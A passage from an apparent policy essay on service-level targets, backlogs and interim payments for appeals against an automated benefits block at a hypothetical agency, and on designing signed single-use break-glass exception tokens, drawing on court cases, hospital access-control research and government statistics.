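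Percentiles have a weakness too, because finishing an appeal that has already missed the 14 days no longer improves the figure. Staff therefore have a reason to leave it and work on newer ones. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of Current to Proposed Measures* lists an earlier federal goal for second-level unemployment appeals that reduced this problem by setting three targets: 50% within 45 days, 80% within 75 and 95% within 150. The last 5% could still wait indefinitely.

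The U.S. Department of Labor also measures the average age of open appeals. Its *Core Measures* (2007) explains that this helps states predict their future performance, since appeals that are already old will be decided late. A 2020 version limited the average to 30 days for first-level appeals and 40 for second-level ones. A department notice about a June 2026 training conference still lists the average among three core measures for appeals. But many new cases can keep the average low even when one case is very old, so the agency needs a separate limit on the age of its oldest open appeal.

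Urgent cases need a shorter deadline. In US health insurance, a request for treatment generally counts as urgent if the standard wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The invented agency could ask whether a claimant will run out of money for food, medicine or rent before the standard deadline. The test has to be fairly strict, because moving one case forward delays others. If half the claimants qualify, the fast track will soon have its own queue.

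A separate track for urgent requests may also make little difference. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace took a median of one day to process urgent requests in 2025 and 0.9 days to process standard ones.

Reviewers can meet any of these targets by upholding every decision after a glance at the file. To guard against this, the Labor Department has evaluators score a sample of first-level appeals each quarter, and at least 80% of them should receive 85% or more of the available points. The invented agency could score the 29 appeals it already audits each month, checking whether the reviewer answered every ground of appeal, obtained missing evidence and named the fact that decided the result. At least 24 would have to pass.

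| Part of the service level | The invented agency's promise |
|---|---|
| Clock starts | The day an appeal arrives, complete or not |
| Clock stops | The day the payment arrives, or the day the agency sends reasons for refusing it |
| Standard appeals | 95% of those received each month finish within 14 days |
| Urgent appeals | 95% of those received each month finish within 72 hours |
| Oldest case | No appeal stays open for more than 30 days |
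| Quality | At least 80% of a random sample score 85% or more |

The words "of those received" matter because a rate based only on decided appeals leaves out people who are still waiting. If 580 appeals arrive in a month and reviewers promptly decide only the newest 320, every decision is on time, but only 55% of the people who appealed get an answer.

### Official deadlines and actual waits

US insurers often require a doctor to obtain their approval, called prior authorisation, before a treatment. Since 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health programmes, has required insurers in these programmes to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). They must also give a specific reason for a refusal. The time limits do not apply to drugs or to plans on the federal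 marketplace. An insurer can obtain an extension of the standard limit to 14 days in total, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

These are limits on the first decision. A patient who receives a refusal on the seventh day has not yet begun an appeal.

In 2025, when the standard limits were 14 or 15 days, the median wait for an answer was already about one day in each of the three markets KFF studied. The new limit will therefore matter mainly for slow cases. Insurers do not have to report the range of waiting times, so the published figures contain little information about those cases. The medians also combine approvals with refusals. Insurers approved at least 82% of standard requests in every market, so if software approves simple requests within minutes, the median could be very short even if patients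 wait much longer for a refusal. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care in the previous two years.

Under the US federal standard for unemployment insurance appeals, a state substantially complies if it decides at least 60% of first-level appeals within 30 days and at least 80% within 45 days (eCFR). Washington Employment Security Department's *ETA 9054 Lower Authority Appeals* (2026) reports how long the state took to decide the 2,392 appeals that it completed in April 2026.

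| Time taken | Appeals | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 655 | 27% |
| 31–45 days | 1,346 | 84% |
| 46–60 days | 247 | 94% |
| 61–90 days | 132 | 99% |
| Over 90 days | 12 | 100% |

In that month Washington missed the 30-day deadline by a wide margin and met the 45-day one. More than half of its decisions came between the two deadlines. Staff may have been working towards the later date, or scheduling a hearing may take about a month. The table covers only decided appeals, so it omits anyone still waiting at the end of April.

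Michigan was faster, with most first-level appeals taking about 24 days, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*. The same state agency made about 21% of its benefit payments incorrectly. That figure covers payments, not appeal decisions, but it illustrates why a report on speed should also measure accuracy.

The Platform Work Directive gives a platform two weeks from receiving a worker's request to reply in writing. This limit applies to every case, so it protects workers better than a percentile target does. A platform can meet the deadline by repeating its original reasons, although the directive requires the reply to be precise and adequately substantiated. National laws were not due until December 2026, so it is too early to compare platforms' performance with the deadline.

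UK benefit claimants wait much longer. Toth reports in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules* that appeals take an average of nine months to decide, and that 129,000 cases are waiting for the First-tier Tribunal, the independent body that hears them.

### The arithmetic of the queue

The invented agency's four reviewers have 480 hours a month between them, enough to decide 320 appeals. They receive 290, which take up 91% of their time. That leaves room for only 30 extra appeals a month, even if the reviewers do no audits and examine no exceptions. If an employer's payroll mistake produces 300 extra appeals at once, the reviewers will need ten months to clear them.

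Managers can estimate the average wait by counting open files. Little's law, a standard result in the mathematics of queues, relates the two:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open appeals, *λ* is the number that arrive each month, and *W* is the average time an appeal stays open, in months. If 290 appeals arrive each month and each stays open for half a month, about 145 will be open at any time. A manager who counts 290 open appeals instead can infer that the average time has risen to a month.

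The law applies to long-run averages in a queue with no steady growth or decline, so it gives only a rough estimate of the UK tribunal's pace. A queue of 129,000 and a wait of nine months imply about 14,300 completed appeals a month. To cut the average wait to three months at that pace, the tribunal would have to reduce its queue to about 43,000.

Suppose appeals to the invented agency double to 580 a month. The reviewers still decide 320, so the backlog grows by 260 a month. After three months it has grown by 780 appeals, or about 2.4 months of work. If the reviewers take the oldest cases first, somebody who appeals at that point will wait roughly ten weeks before anyone opens the file.

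The agency would break its 14-day promise long before then. Its reviewers decide about 147 appeals in 14 days, so once more than that are waiting, a new appeal will probably be decided late. The backlog would reach that size in under three weeks. Reports on completed appeals would show the problem only later, because they leave out appeals still in the queue. Managers should therefore check the number of open appeals every week.

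If appeals fell back to 290 a month after the three-month surge, the same four reviewers would need 26 months to clear the backlog of 780 cases. Eight reviewers would need a little over two months. The agency could train staff from other departments in advance and borrow them when the queue passes a set length, which costs less than employing eight reviewers all year.

Oregon's queue of unemployment appeals grew in both November 2025 and January 2026. State of Oregon's *November 2025 5130* (2025) lists 1,373 first-level appeals filed and 1,183 disposed of. State of Oregon's *January 2026 5130* (2026) lists 1,556 filed and 1,231 disposed of. The clearance rate, which is completed cases divided by new ones, was 86% in November and 79% in January. Part of the growth may be seasonal, since unemployment often rises in winter, and a January backlog does little lasting harm if the office catches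 up by spring. The National Center for State Courts' *Appellate Court Performance Measures* includes the clearance rate alongside the time to a decision, the age of pending cases and a survey on the quality of service.

### Appeals that software helps to write

Appeals could double even if the agency blocked no more claims, if the appeal rate rose from about 7% to 14.5%. It is reasonable to expect more people to appeal, because writing a letter takes time and confidence, and language models can now do much of the writing.

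Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* describes two tenants who could not afford lawyers and used AI legal software to win an appeal against their housing association. This suggests such tools can help people with a good case, but one appeal is not evidence of a general rise in appeals. An organisation can check for a rise by comparing its numbers of appeals and adverse decisions each month. If both rise together, the cause is probably its own system and not the new tools.

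More appeals could be a good sign, because most of the people whom the hypothetical agency wrongly blocks never appeal. If the software brings in these people, the agency will correct errors it used to miss. If it mostly brings in people whose claims the agency rightly blocked, most of the extra appeals will each take an hour and a half and change nothing. The agency could check which is happening by reviewing a sample of the new appeals.

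Longer letters could create a backlog even if the number of appeals stayed the same. If each review took two hours instead of an hour and a half, the usual 290 appeals would need 580 hours, 100 more than the reviewers have. The agency can limit this by asking on its appeal form which fact is wrong and what evidence shows it. Marsh could answer both questions in one sentence. Refusing appeals because software wrote them would be a mistake, since it would hurt the people who most need help with writing, and the payslip is just as genuine whoever or whatever wrote the letter.

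The agency could also use software to grant obvious appeals, such as those about duplicate payroll returns. For four reviewers to keep up with 580 appeals a month, the software would have to grant 260 of them (45%). That seems optimistic unless one fault causes most of the errors, in which case the agency should repair the fault.

### A compulsory first stage

Many organisations require people to request an internal review before they can appeal to an independent body. This is often sensible, because the organisation can correct a simple mistake in days, without a hearing. The danger is that the organisation also controls when, or whether, the person reaches the independent body.

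Mandatory Reconsideration is such a stage, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it for most working-age benefits in the UK. When the DWP refused a late request, it used to treat the claimant as having no right to appeal. In August 2017, three judges of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, unanimously ruled this unlawful (Garden Court North Chambers, *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful*, 2017).

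The department had argued that claimants could still ask a court for judicial review. According to New Law Journal, the judges noted that nobody had done so in 1,544,805 reconsideration decisions since 2013. They held that the department's position would make it a "gatekeeper to the independent tribunal system". A claimant who requests a reconsideration within 13 months of the original decision can now appeal even if the department thinks there was no good reason for the delay.

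The DWP could still block an appeal at the first stage by withholding the reconsideration notice. In the Upper Tribunal's *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), a man wanted to challenge how the DWP had treated his housing costs in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP declined to issue the notice because a "policy issue" was involved. The First-tier Tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction without the notice and struck out his appeal in October 2024.

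The Upper Tribunal allowed his appeal against that decision in October 2025, almost a year later. It held that the department's conduct could only mean that the department had considered whether to revise its decision. He represented himself throughout the Upper Tribunal case. Other claimants in his position might reasonably have concluded from the first ruling that they had no case, even though the first tribunal had never examined their housing costs.

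A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts the number of outstanding reconsiderations in October 2026 at 173,000: 88,500 for Universal Credit, 71,000 for Personal Independence Payment, 12,300 for children's Disability Living Allowance and 1,200 for retirement services. The answer does not give waiting times, and a large queue can move quickly, so these figures do not establish that any particular claim is late.

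To keep the first stage of review from becoming a barrier, an organisation should set a deadline after which the person may go to the independent reviewer, even if the first stage has not produced an answer. The person should have to show only that they asked for a review and when. A missing notice from the organisation should never count against them.

### Who bears the loss during the wait

While an appeal is pending, the organisation can suspend the decision, so that an existing benefit or account continues. It can also pay provisionally, which suits a new claim like Marsh's, and recover the money if the appeal fails. Or it can let the decision stand and compensate the person if the appeal succeeds.

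The classic argument against letting a decision stand during an appeal comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City could end someone's welfare payments after giving seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing. The recipient could appear before an official and question witnesses only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped. Anyone who won then received the missing money.

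The court held, by five votes to three, that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required a hearing before the payments ended. Welfare recipients by definition had almost nothing else to live on. Someone who wrongly lost the payments would have to spend their time finding food and shelter, which would make it harder to fight the decision. Paying them the money later would not undo the hardship of going without it.

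The city had replied that hearings were expensive, and that it would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. The majority accepted that these costs were real, but thought the city could reduce them by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the ruling might hurt the people it was meant to protect. If officials could not easily stop a payment, they would investigate applicants much more thoroughly before starting one, and eligible people would wait longer for their first cheque. The objection also applies to automated systems, because an agency that must keep paying during every appeal may set its software to block more new claims.

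Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court refused to extend the rule to disability benefits. It weighed three things: how much the person would lose, how likely the existing procedure was to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the decisions relied largely on medical reports, so the court thought an earlier hearing would add less. It decided this even though people could wait more than a year for a decision after their benefits stopped. Organisations can usefully weigh the same three things, but they should include the length of their own queue when they estimate the loss.

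Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules* describes a 2025 English case over a smaller loss. The DWP diverted part of a tenant's benefit to his housing association to cover rent and arrears. Its guidance allowed it to grant a social landlord's request for such payments "without further investigation". The tenant was disputing the rent with his landlord and said the department would have discovered this if it had asked him. He could request a review only afterwards, and the review could take 50 days or more.

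The High Court held that the process was unfair because the tenant had no chance to respond before the decision. The department later revised its guidance, and according to the judgment in *Debbie Jane Shakoor, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the new version appears to address the court's criticisms. Letting someone respond before a decision takes far less work than a full hearing, and in this case one message to the tenant could have revealed the dispute.

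The invented agency can estimate what each choice would cost. If its 290 monthly appeals concern claims worth £100 a week and 40% succeed, the agency owes money to 116 claimants and nothing to the other 174.

| Length of the wait | Paid to people not entitled, if the agency pays provisionally | Withheld from people who are entitled, if the block stands |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | £34,800 | £23,200 |
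| Ten weeks | £174,000 | £116,000 |

The table does not show which choice is better, because the agency would recover some of the first amount and eventually pay all of the second. A claimant who loses £200 for two weeks may fall behind with the rent, while the agency can absorb a much larger sum. In the table, a slow queue makes both choices five times as expensive, so prompt appeals protect public money as well as the claimant.

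Provisional payment can also attract appeals from people who know they will lose but want the money for a few more weeks. Organised fraudsters could do the same under many false names. The agency can reduce these risks by confirming each claimant's identity before paying, limiting the payment to what the person needs for food and rent, and setting a maximum number of weeks. It should also agree an affordable repayment plan if the appeal fails, because recovering everything at once could cause the hardship that the payment prevented.

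The choice should depend on the grade the agency has already given the decision. If the harm is serious and hard to undo, the agency should suspend the decision or pay provisionally unless it has specific evidence of fraud. A bank should normally keep its hold on a suspicious transfer, but it could still release enough for the customer to buy groceries. A decision to hide a comment can usually stand for a few days.

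### When the deadline passes

A deadline is not binding unless missing it has a consequence. The mildest consequence is escalation, which automatically sends a late appeal to a senior reviewer or an outside body. This works well when somebody has forgotten a file, but it does little during a surge in appeals, because the senior reviewer soon has a queue too.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, escalates some appeals automatically. An insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal, or misses its deadline for deciding the appeal, must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested this automatic outside review may encourage insurers to examine their refusals more carefully the first time.

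The rules can instead set a default result for when a deadline passes. *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (2013), from the Code of Federal Regulations, includes, just before the unemployment rules, a procedure that gave a review board 120 days to decide a case it had accepted. If the board took longer, the earlier judge's decision became final. This guaranteed that the case would end, and the parties had already had a decision from a judge. The same default would be unjust at the invented agency, because the agency could defeat an appeal by ignoring it.

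Deciding late appeals in the claimant's favour by default gives the agency a reason to be punctual, but it also pays people who were not entitled and rewards anyone who can drag out a case. A better default is a provisional payment that starts when the deadline passes and continues until a reviewer decides. The claimant gets money to live on, and the agency can still reach the right result. After three months of doubled appeals, nearly every new case would trigger this payment, and the cost would give managers a strong reason to find more reviewers.

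If late cases keep accumulating, the agency should block fewer claims. At the doubled appeal rate, four reviewers can handle the appeals from about 2,200 blocks a month, so the agency would have to block about 1,800 fewer claims. If the error rate is the same among those claims, about 270 of the blocks would have been wrong, but the agency would also pay more than 1,500 claims it should have refused. It should therefore start with the blocks it has least reason to trust, such as those where the score barely reaches 70 or where appeals keep revealing the same false input.

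## Designing a break-glass exception

The invented agency promises to finish urgent appeals within 72 hours, but some people will come to harm sooner. A break-glass exception can help them within minutes, but the features that make it fast also make it easier to misuse. Hospitals and security researchers have long faced the same problem in deciding who may open a file.

### Emergency access to hospital records

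Hospital computer systems usually restrict who can open a patient's record. If an unconscious patient arrives at night and the doctor on duty isn't allowed to open their record, the doctor could miss a drug allergy. Opening the record without consent intrudes on the patient's privacy, but giving the wrong drug could kill them.

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) traces the term "break-glass" to fire alarms that people set off by breaking a glass cover. *Break-Glass* (Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, 2004), a white paper from trade associations of medical equipment makers, dealt with staff who could not log in because the normal procedure had failed. The usual solution was to create emergency accounts in advance and keep the login details on paper or a smart card, sometimes in a glass cabinet. The hospital then had to monitor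 the accounts and clean up after each use. Such accounts are simple, but they often carry far more power than one emergency requires.

A hospital in Porto tried to give staff only the access they needed. More than 500 doctors used its record system every day, and most could not see especially sensitive information, such as HIV results. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes a way for doctors to override a refusal. The system warns the user, freezes until they choose a reason or give up, notifies their superior and logs what they do. Previously, staff could enter the records room and read any file, and the hospital would learn of it only if somebody saw them.

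The hospital had not yet put the whole procedure into use, but Ferreira and colleagues already worried that managers would receive too many notifications to read. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a similar arrangement for genetic test reports, in which staff must justify their access afterwards.

US certification of health record software requires an emergency access function. Since 2017, developers have met this requirement by attesting that their software complies, according to *Emergency access* (2024), a guidance page from ONC, the federal office for health IT. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that the function would work well in an emergency.

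### Optimistic access control

Refusing access can do harm, though security staff often treat it as the safe choice. Peisert and Bishop (2010) point out in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that too little access can stop people from doing their jobs, much as an attack on the system would, while too much invites breaches.

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of an employee who arrives early to print an urgent proposal. Someone has changed the printer settings, and the only person allowed to correct them is not there. Povey divides users' possible actions into three kinds: legitimate actions, which the rules allow; dangerous actions, which the rules forbid; and questionable actions, such as correcting the printer settings, which may be reasonable but need more permission than the user has.

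Most systems allow only legitimate actions. Povey's "optimistic" system assumes that most users are honest, so it also allows questionable actions, which an administrator checks later. The system must identify each user and keep a log that nobody can rewrite. Every questionable action also needs a compensating transaction, a second action that returns the data to a valid state. Povey thought this approach suited urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but he preferred strict controls in finance because of the risk of fraud.

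Brucker and Petritsch replace the all-powerful emergency account with emergency levels. Let *P*₀ be the set of actions that the normal rules permit. Each emergency level permits everything in *P*₀ and something more, so two levels might be nested like this:

*P*₀ ⊂ *P*₁ ⊂ *P*₂

When a user requests an action, the system looks for the smallest active set that contains it, so a minor emergency does not unlock powers meant for a disaster. Each level can carry obligations, such as more detailed logging, and a separate policy sets out who may activate each level. At the invented agency, *P*₁ might let trained staff release one week's payment. *P*₂ might let them release two weeks' payment after a flood, but only once a director had activated it.

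A policy also has to deal with missing evidence. A claimant may say she has no food but be unable to prove it that evening. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) note that earlier break-glass languages treated a lack of evidence as proof that there was no emergency. Their language, Rumpole, lets a policy distinguish between evidence that there is no emergency and a lack of evidence either way. The agency could refuse an exception in the first case and release a smaller sum in the second.

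### From opening a file to lifting a block

A break-glass exception to an automated decision changes what happens to the person concerned, whereas one in a hospital gives staff access to information. Staff may need the exception because an automated block is plainly wrong, or because nobody yet knows whether the block is right and waiting to find out would be dangerous. In the second case, the exception prevents harm without settling whether the person is entitled to what was blocked.

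Payments fit Povey's model better than hospital records do, because an agency can ask for its money back but a hospital cannot undo a doctor's reading of a file. The agency will not always recover the money, so the exception should release only what the person needs until a reviewer can examine the case. Other decisions are harder to reverse. A hospital cannot take back an operation, and a platform that restores a suspended account cannot recall threats the owner then sends.

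Staff should use an exception only if serious harm is likely before the fastest appeal would end, and if the organisation can accept the consequences of being wrong. They should also use it only in the person's favour, because blocking somebody in an emergency is a new adverse decision that requires reasons and its own appeal.

### The life of an exception token

Omar Reid's claim at the invented agency is worth £100 a week. The software has matched him to the payroll record of another man with the same name and date of birth and blocked the claim. At 16:10 on Friday 17 April, Reid phones to say that his electricity meter will run out overnight and he has a baby at home. An urgent appeal could take until Monday afternoon.

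Priya Nair, who takes the call, opens a request linked to Reid's claim and the block. She has to give a reason, so she selects "no money for food, heating or medicine" from a short list and adds a note of what she has checked. Reid has sent a photograph of his meter, and the address on the payroll record is 200 miles from his home. The agency can later count similar cases by the reason selected, and a reviewer can see from the note what Nair knew.

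A separate permissions service then confirms that Nair has completed the training, is on duty, has no recorded connection with Reid and is authorised to release £100. Nair, not the service, judges whether Reid is telling the truth. If the sum were above her limit, the request would go to a supervisor.

The service issues the token and signs it cryptographically so that the payment system can detect any alteration. The payment system also checks the claim number, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the token, then sends £100 to Reid's account. The token has no other effect, so Nair cannot use it to change Reid's bank details, and the block still applies to future payments.

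| Field | What it is for | Entry for Reid's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | Connects the token to its log and review | EX-0412 |
| Case | Prevents its use for anyone else | Claim 23581, blocked 15 April |
| Person asking | Shows where the request came from | Omar Reid, by phone |
| Issuer and authority | Shows who is responsible and what they may do | Priya Nair, trained call handler, limit £100 |
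| Reason | Lets a reviewer judge the decision | No money for heating; meter photograph; payroll address does not match |
| Permitted action | Limits the effect | Pay £100 to the account already on file |
| Uses | Prevents a second payment | One |
| Valid period | Ends the permission automatically | 17 April, 16:25 to 20:00 |
| Alerts | Makes the exception visible at once | Duty manager, reviewer, Reid |
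| Review | Ensures that somebody examines it | Reviewer 2, by 21 April |
| Signature | Reveals any alteration | Permissions service |

The alert to Reid goes to the number already on his file, because the caller could be impersonating him. It tells him that the payment is provisional and he may have to repay it. The duty manager can withdraw the token before the payment leaves. After that, the agency can only try to recover the money. A signed token cannot change, so the agency records its use or withdrawal in a separate log under the token's number.

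Reviewer 2, who took no part in the exception, must decide separately whether Nair acted reasonably on what she knew and whether Reid was entitled to the money. If Reid had sent a false photograph, Nair might still have acted reasonably. If the agency punished her for every mistaken payment, its staff would soon refuse to issue exceptions.

The exception also opens an appeal automatically, so Reid does not have to make a second request. The reviewer removes the other man's payroll record, releases the claim and logs the cause as a wrong input. Without this correction, the software would block Reid's next payment too, and Nair or a colleague would have to issue another exception.

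No published standard appears to define an exception token for automated decisions. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, has a "break the glass" code, but it covers access to health information. An agency could build its token on JSON Web Tokens, a common internet standard with fields for the issuer, the subject, the expiry time and a unique ID. The agency would have to define its own fields for the reason, the permitted action and the review date.

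*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes the nearest published design. A health professional submits a patient's biometric identity and measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Software infers the type of emergency and the relevant categories of the patient's record. A separate authority then signs an "Emergency Override Token" that names the professional, the patient, the permitted categories and a time limit.

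Muslim and Grégoire simulated six kinds of emergency with artificial records. In a record of 500 items, the share the token opened ranged from 7% for low blood sugar to 22% for trauma. These figures don't show whether a doctor would have needed the items that stayed closed. The design also depends on instruments to detect the emergency, and no instrument can detect whether a family will run out of money on Saturday. The agency can copy the signature, the narrow scope and the time limit, but it still needs somebody like Nair to judge the reason.

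### Approval, duration and who can ask

An organisation could require two people to approve each exception. This makes it harder for an employee to use an exception to pay a friend, or for a persuasive caller to get one by deceiving a single tired person. But the second approver may not be available. If each approver answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both will answer in time for only 81% of requests.

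Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) recommend several approvers in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper promoting a security design from a company where two of them work. It concerns accounts that can reach large amounts of data. One bad approval for such an account could expose millions of people, whereas a mistake by Nair could cost the agency £100. One approver is enough for small, recoverable sums, but larger sums should need two. If the second approver does not answer, the first should still be able to release a small sum.

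A manager who examines the evidence before the payment can prevent a loss, whereas a later reviewer may only discover it. But a careful examination beforehand is effectively an appeal and would take about as long. Checking only Nair's authority in advance takes seconds, and a reviewer can examine her judgement the following week.

Later review works only if reviewers have time for it. If reviewing an exception takes half an hour, the agency's 40 exceptions a month take 20 of the 45 hours its reviewers have left after appeals. Reviewing 90 exceptions a month would take all 45 hours, leaving none for audits. The agency should give each review a deadline and a named reviewer, and suspend an issuer's powers if reviews of their exceptions fall behind.

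A single-use token limits the damage if someone steals it or the issuer makes a mistake. Bistolfi and colleagues argue that emergency accounts with permanent powers cause the incidents they are supposed to solve. Their main example is a breach at Microsoft, but they say the attacker got in through an old test account, so it illustrates the danger of permanent powers in general better than that of emergency accounts. The case for single use does not depend on this example, because a permission is useless to anyone who steals it after it has expired.

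Some problems recur, however. If the agency cannot correct the payroll data that falsely matches Reid with the other man, he will need help every week. A standing exception would spare him the calls, but it could hide the fault and remain in place after his circumstances change. It should override only the false match and expire unless a reviewer renews it.

Staff have to act for the unconscious patient in the hospital, who cannot request an exception, but Reid can request one himself, and he knows when his electricity will run out. If claimants can make requests, some will be exaggerated or false, and the process may favour people who are good at asking. But without those requests, the agency's staff would have to guess who is in danger. Anyone should therefore be able to ask for an exception, but only authorised staff should be able to issue the token.

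### Who must not issue one, and what none should permit

An automated system must not be able to issue its own exceptions. Staff need exceptions because the system's result may be wrong, and software that gets a claim wrong may get the emergency wrong too. A fraudster who learned which answers the software accepted could also collect thousands of payments overnight, whereas Nair can take only a few calls an hour. If Nair abuses her powers, she can lose them or her job, so she has a reason to be careful that software lacks.

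The agency should enforce this separation technically by denying the scoring software access to the service that signs tokens. Software can still flag urgent cases or fill in the request for Nair to check. It can also grant obvious appeals, because doing so applies the agency's rules rather than departing from them.

Some prohibitions should have no exception, and these correspond to the dangerous actions that Povey's optimistic system still refuses. Nobody should be able to turn off the log of exceptions, issue a token to themselves or a relative, or give a violent man his former partner's new address. The first two would defeat the controls on every other exception, and the third could cause a death, which no later review can undo.

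An absolute prohibition will occasionally have a bad result, since nobody can foresee every emergency. Often there is another way to meet the need. If Nair's brother calls, a colleague can handle his request. If the agency has evidence that criminals control a claimant's bank account, it can check her identity and give her a food voucher instead of paying into the account.

### Three existing relatives

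No widely known system does exactly what Reid's token does, but three official arrangements contain parts of it.

| | US redress number | Waiver under M-25-21 | My Health Record emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | Repeated confusion with somebody on a watchlist | A required safeguard for a particular use of AI | Access limits that a patient has set |
| Who grants it | The Department of Homeland Security, after an application | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing | Nobody in advance: the health provider declares an emergency |
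| How long it lasts | No set expiry date | Until the officer revokes it | Up to five days |
| Who checks | The department before issue; screening staff and software on later trips | The agency tracks it and reports it to the White House budget office | The system operator; the patient can also see the access log |

US travellers who are repeatedly delayed because their details resemble those of someone on a watchlist can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. They send identity documents, and if the department confirms the confusion, they can enter a redress number when they book flights, which helps the screening software distinguish them from the other person. The number does not remove anyone from a watchlist or guarantee that they will avoid extra checks.

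A similar number would suit Reid if the agency could not correct the payroll match. But it would not have kept his electricity on that Friday, because the department examines an application before it helps. The traveller also has to prove the mistake and remember the number.

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard, such as human review, after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver protects the agency's operations rather than the person affected by a decision, and it can remove the protection that someone like Reid would need. An exception for one claimant should keep the waiver's useful features, which are a written reason, a named official and a central list that lets people outside the team see how many waivers exist. It should also have an expiry date.

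*Formal Verification of Access Control Model for My Health Record System* (Rivera, 2020) describes two situations in which the law allows emergency access to My Health Record, Australia's national system of digital health records. In the first, there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and the provider cannot obtain the patient's consent. In the second, there are reasonable grounds to believe that access is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to public health or safety.

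The provider declares the emergency and can open the record at once. Even then, the law prohibits access to notes that patients have written only for themselves. Five days is long compared with the few hours in Reid's token, but a hospital may need to consult a record several times during treatment, while Nair needs to make only one payment.

### A right to be an exception

The exceptions described so far are ones that an organisation chooses to offer. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that people have a right to have decision-makers consider whether they are an exception. A data-driven rule, such as a score that predicts whether a borrower will repay, is one derived from patterns in past data. Developers usually train and test these rules by their average performance, so even a very accurate rule may be unsuitable for a particular person.

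Nobody can list all of a rule's exceptions in advance. If someone could, the rule could be corrected to cover them. Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not assume that a rule suits the person it is applied to. Before harming that person, the decision-maker should take enough care to rule out that they are an exception. The care required depends on how serious the harm could be, how fully the rule accounts for the person's circumstances and how uncertain its result remains.

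More information reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others. The agency can phone the employer to find out whether Reid has a second job, but it can't learn from any file what somebody will do years from now. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials who must decide at a baby's birth whether to lock it up for life because it might commit murder. Even if the officials knew everything about the baby, too much would depend on later events to justify such a harm.

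The right to proper consideration differs from a right to have mistakes corrected. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be suitable by chance, but the court would still have violated everyone's right to proper consideration. A careful decision can also be wrong without violating that right. The distinction matters when nobody can prove a mistake. For example, a defendant jailed before trial can never show that he would have come to court if released.

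Cen and Raghavan also explain why automated rules deserve special attention, although human rules have exceptions too. One employer may dislike a CV that another likes, but if many employers use the same software, it may reject the same applicant at all of them. A benefits claimant could face a similar problem if several agencies used one fraud model.

Cen and Raghavan propose a justification before the decision and a way to contest it afterwards. They do not propose an emergency override, but their reasoning supports one. When the harm is serious and imminent and the agency has not had time to rule out a mistake, it should not require Reid to prove his case before it restores his electricity money. The argument does not extend to everyone, because 3,400 of the 4,000 claims that the agency blocks each month are rightly blocked, and treating all of them as exceptions would mean paying every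 one. Cen and Raghavan also reject the idea that people can cancel a decision just by claiming to be exceptions.

The main objection to exceptions is that they favour people who have connections or know the rules. A claimant whose cousin works at the agency, or who knows that "no heating" is on the list of reasons, may receive money on Friday, while another with the same need may wait until Monday because he said only that things were difficult. A strict rule at least treats both alike, and neither has to please staff. It also protects unpopular people, whom staff may be slower to believe.

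American sentencing law offers evidence both for and against allowing exceptions to a rule. As Cen and Raghavan recount, legislators introduced mandatory minimum sentences partly to make punishment fairer and more consistent. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, because a court must consider the individual before imposing such a serious and irrevocable punishment. Some juries had already refused to convict murderers in order to spare them an automatic death sentence. Mandatory sentences also gave more power to prosecutors, who choose charges in private and with little accountability.

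Strict rules had therefore moved discretion to people who were harder to supervise. That weakens the objection but does not prove that open exceptions are fair. Employees at an agency without exceptions may still quietly move a friend's file to the top of the pile. Tokens leave a record of such favours, but not of the people who never received one. The agency should also log the requests it refuses, so a reviewer can compare them with those it grants.

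Asking every caller whether they have money for food, heating and medicine can reduce the advantage of knowing what to say. Nair should also give a reason that would apply to anyone in the same position, such as "His heating will fail before an urgent appeal can finish, and the payroll match looks doubtful," rather than "he seemed genuine."

If the reason for an exception is general enough, the agency could perhaps write it into the software. It should do so when the same facts keep appearing in a form the software can use. A photograph of an electricity meter was not in such a form, because the agency's software had no field for it.

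None of this helps a claimant who does not call. The notice of a block should therefore explain how to ask for emergency help. The agency could also phone some of the people who have not replied, starting with those who have young children.

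## What happens when overrides are used every day

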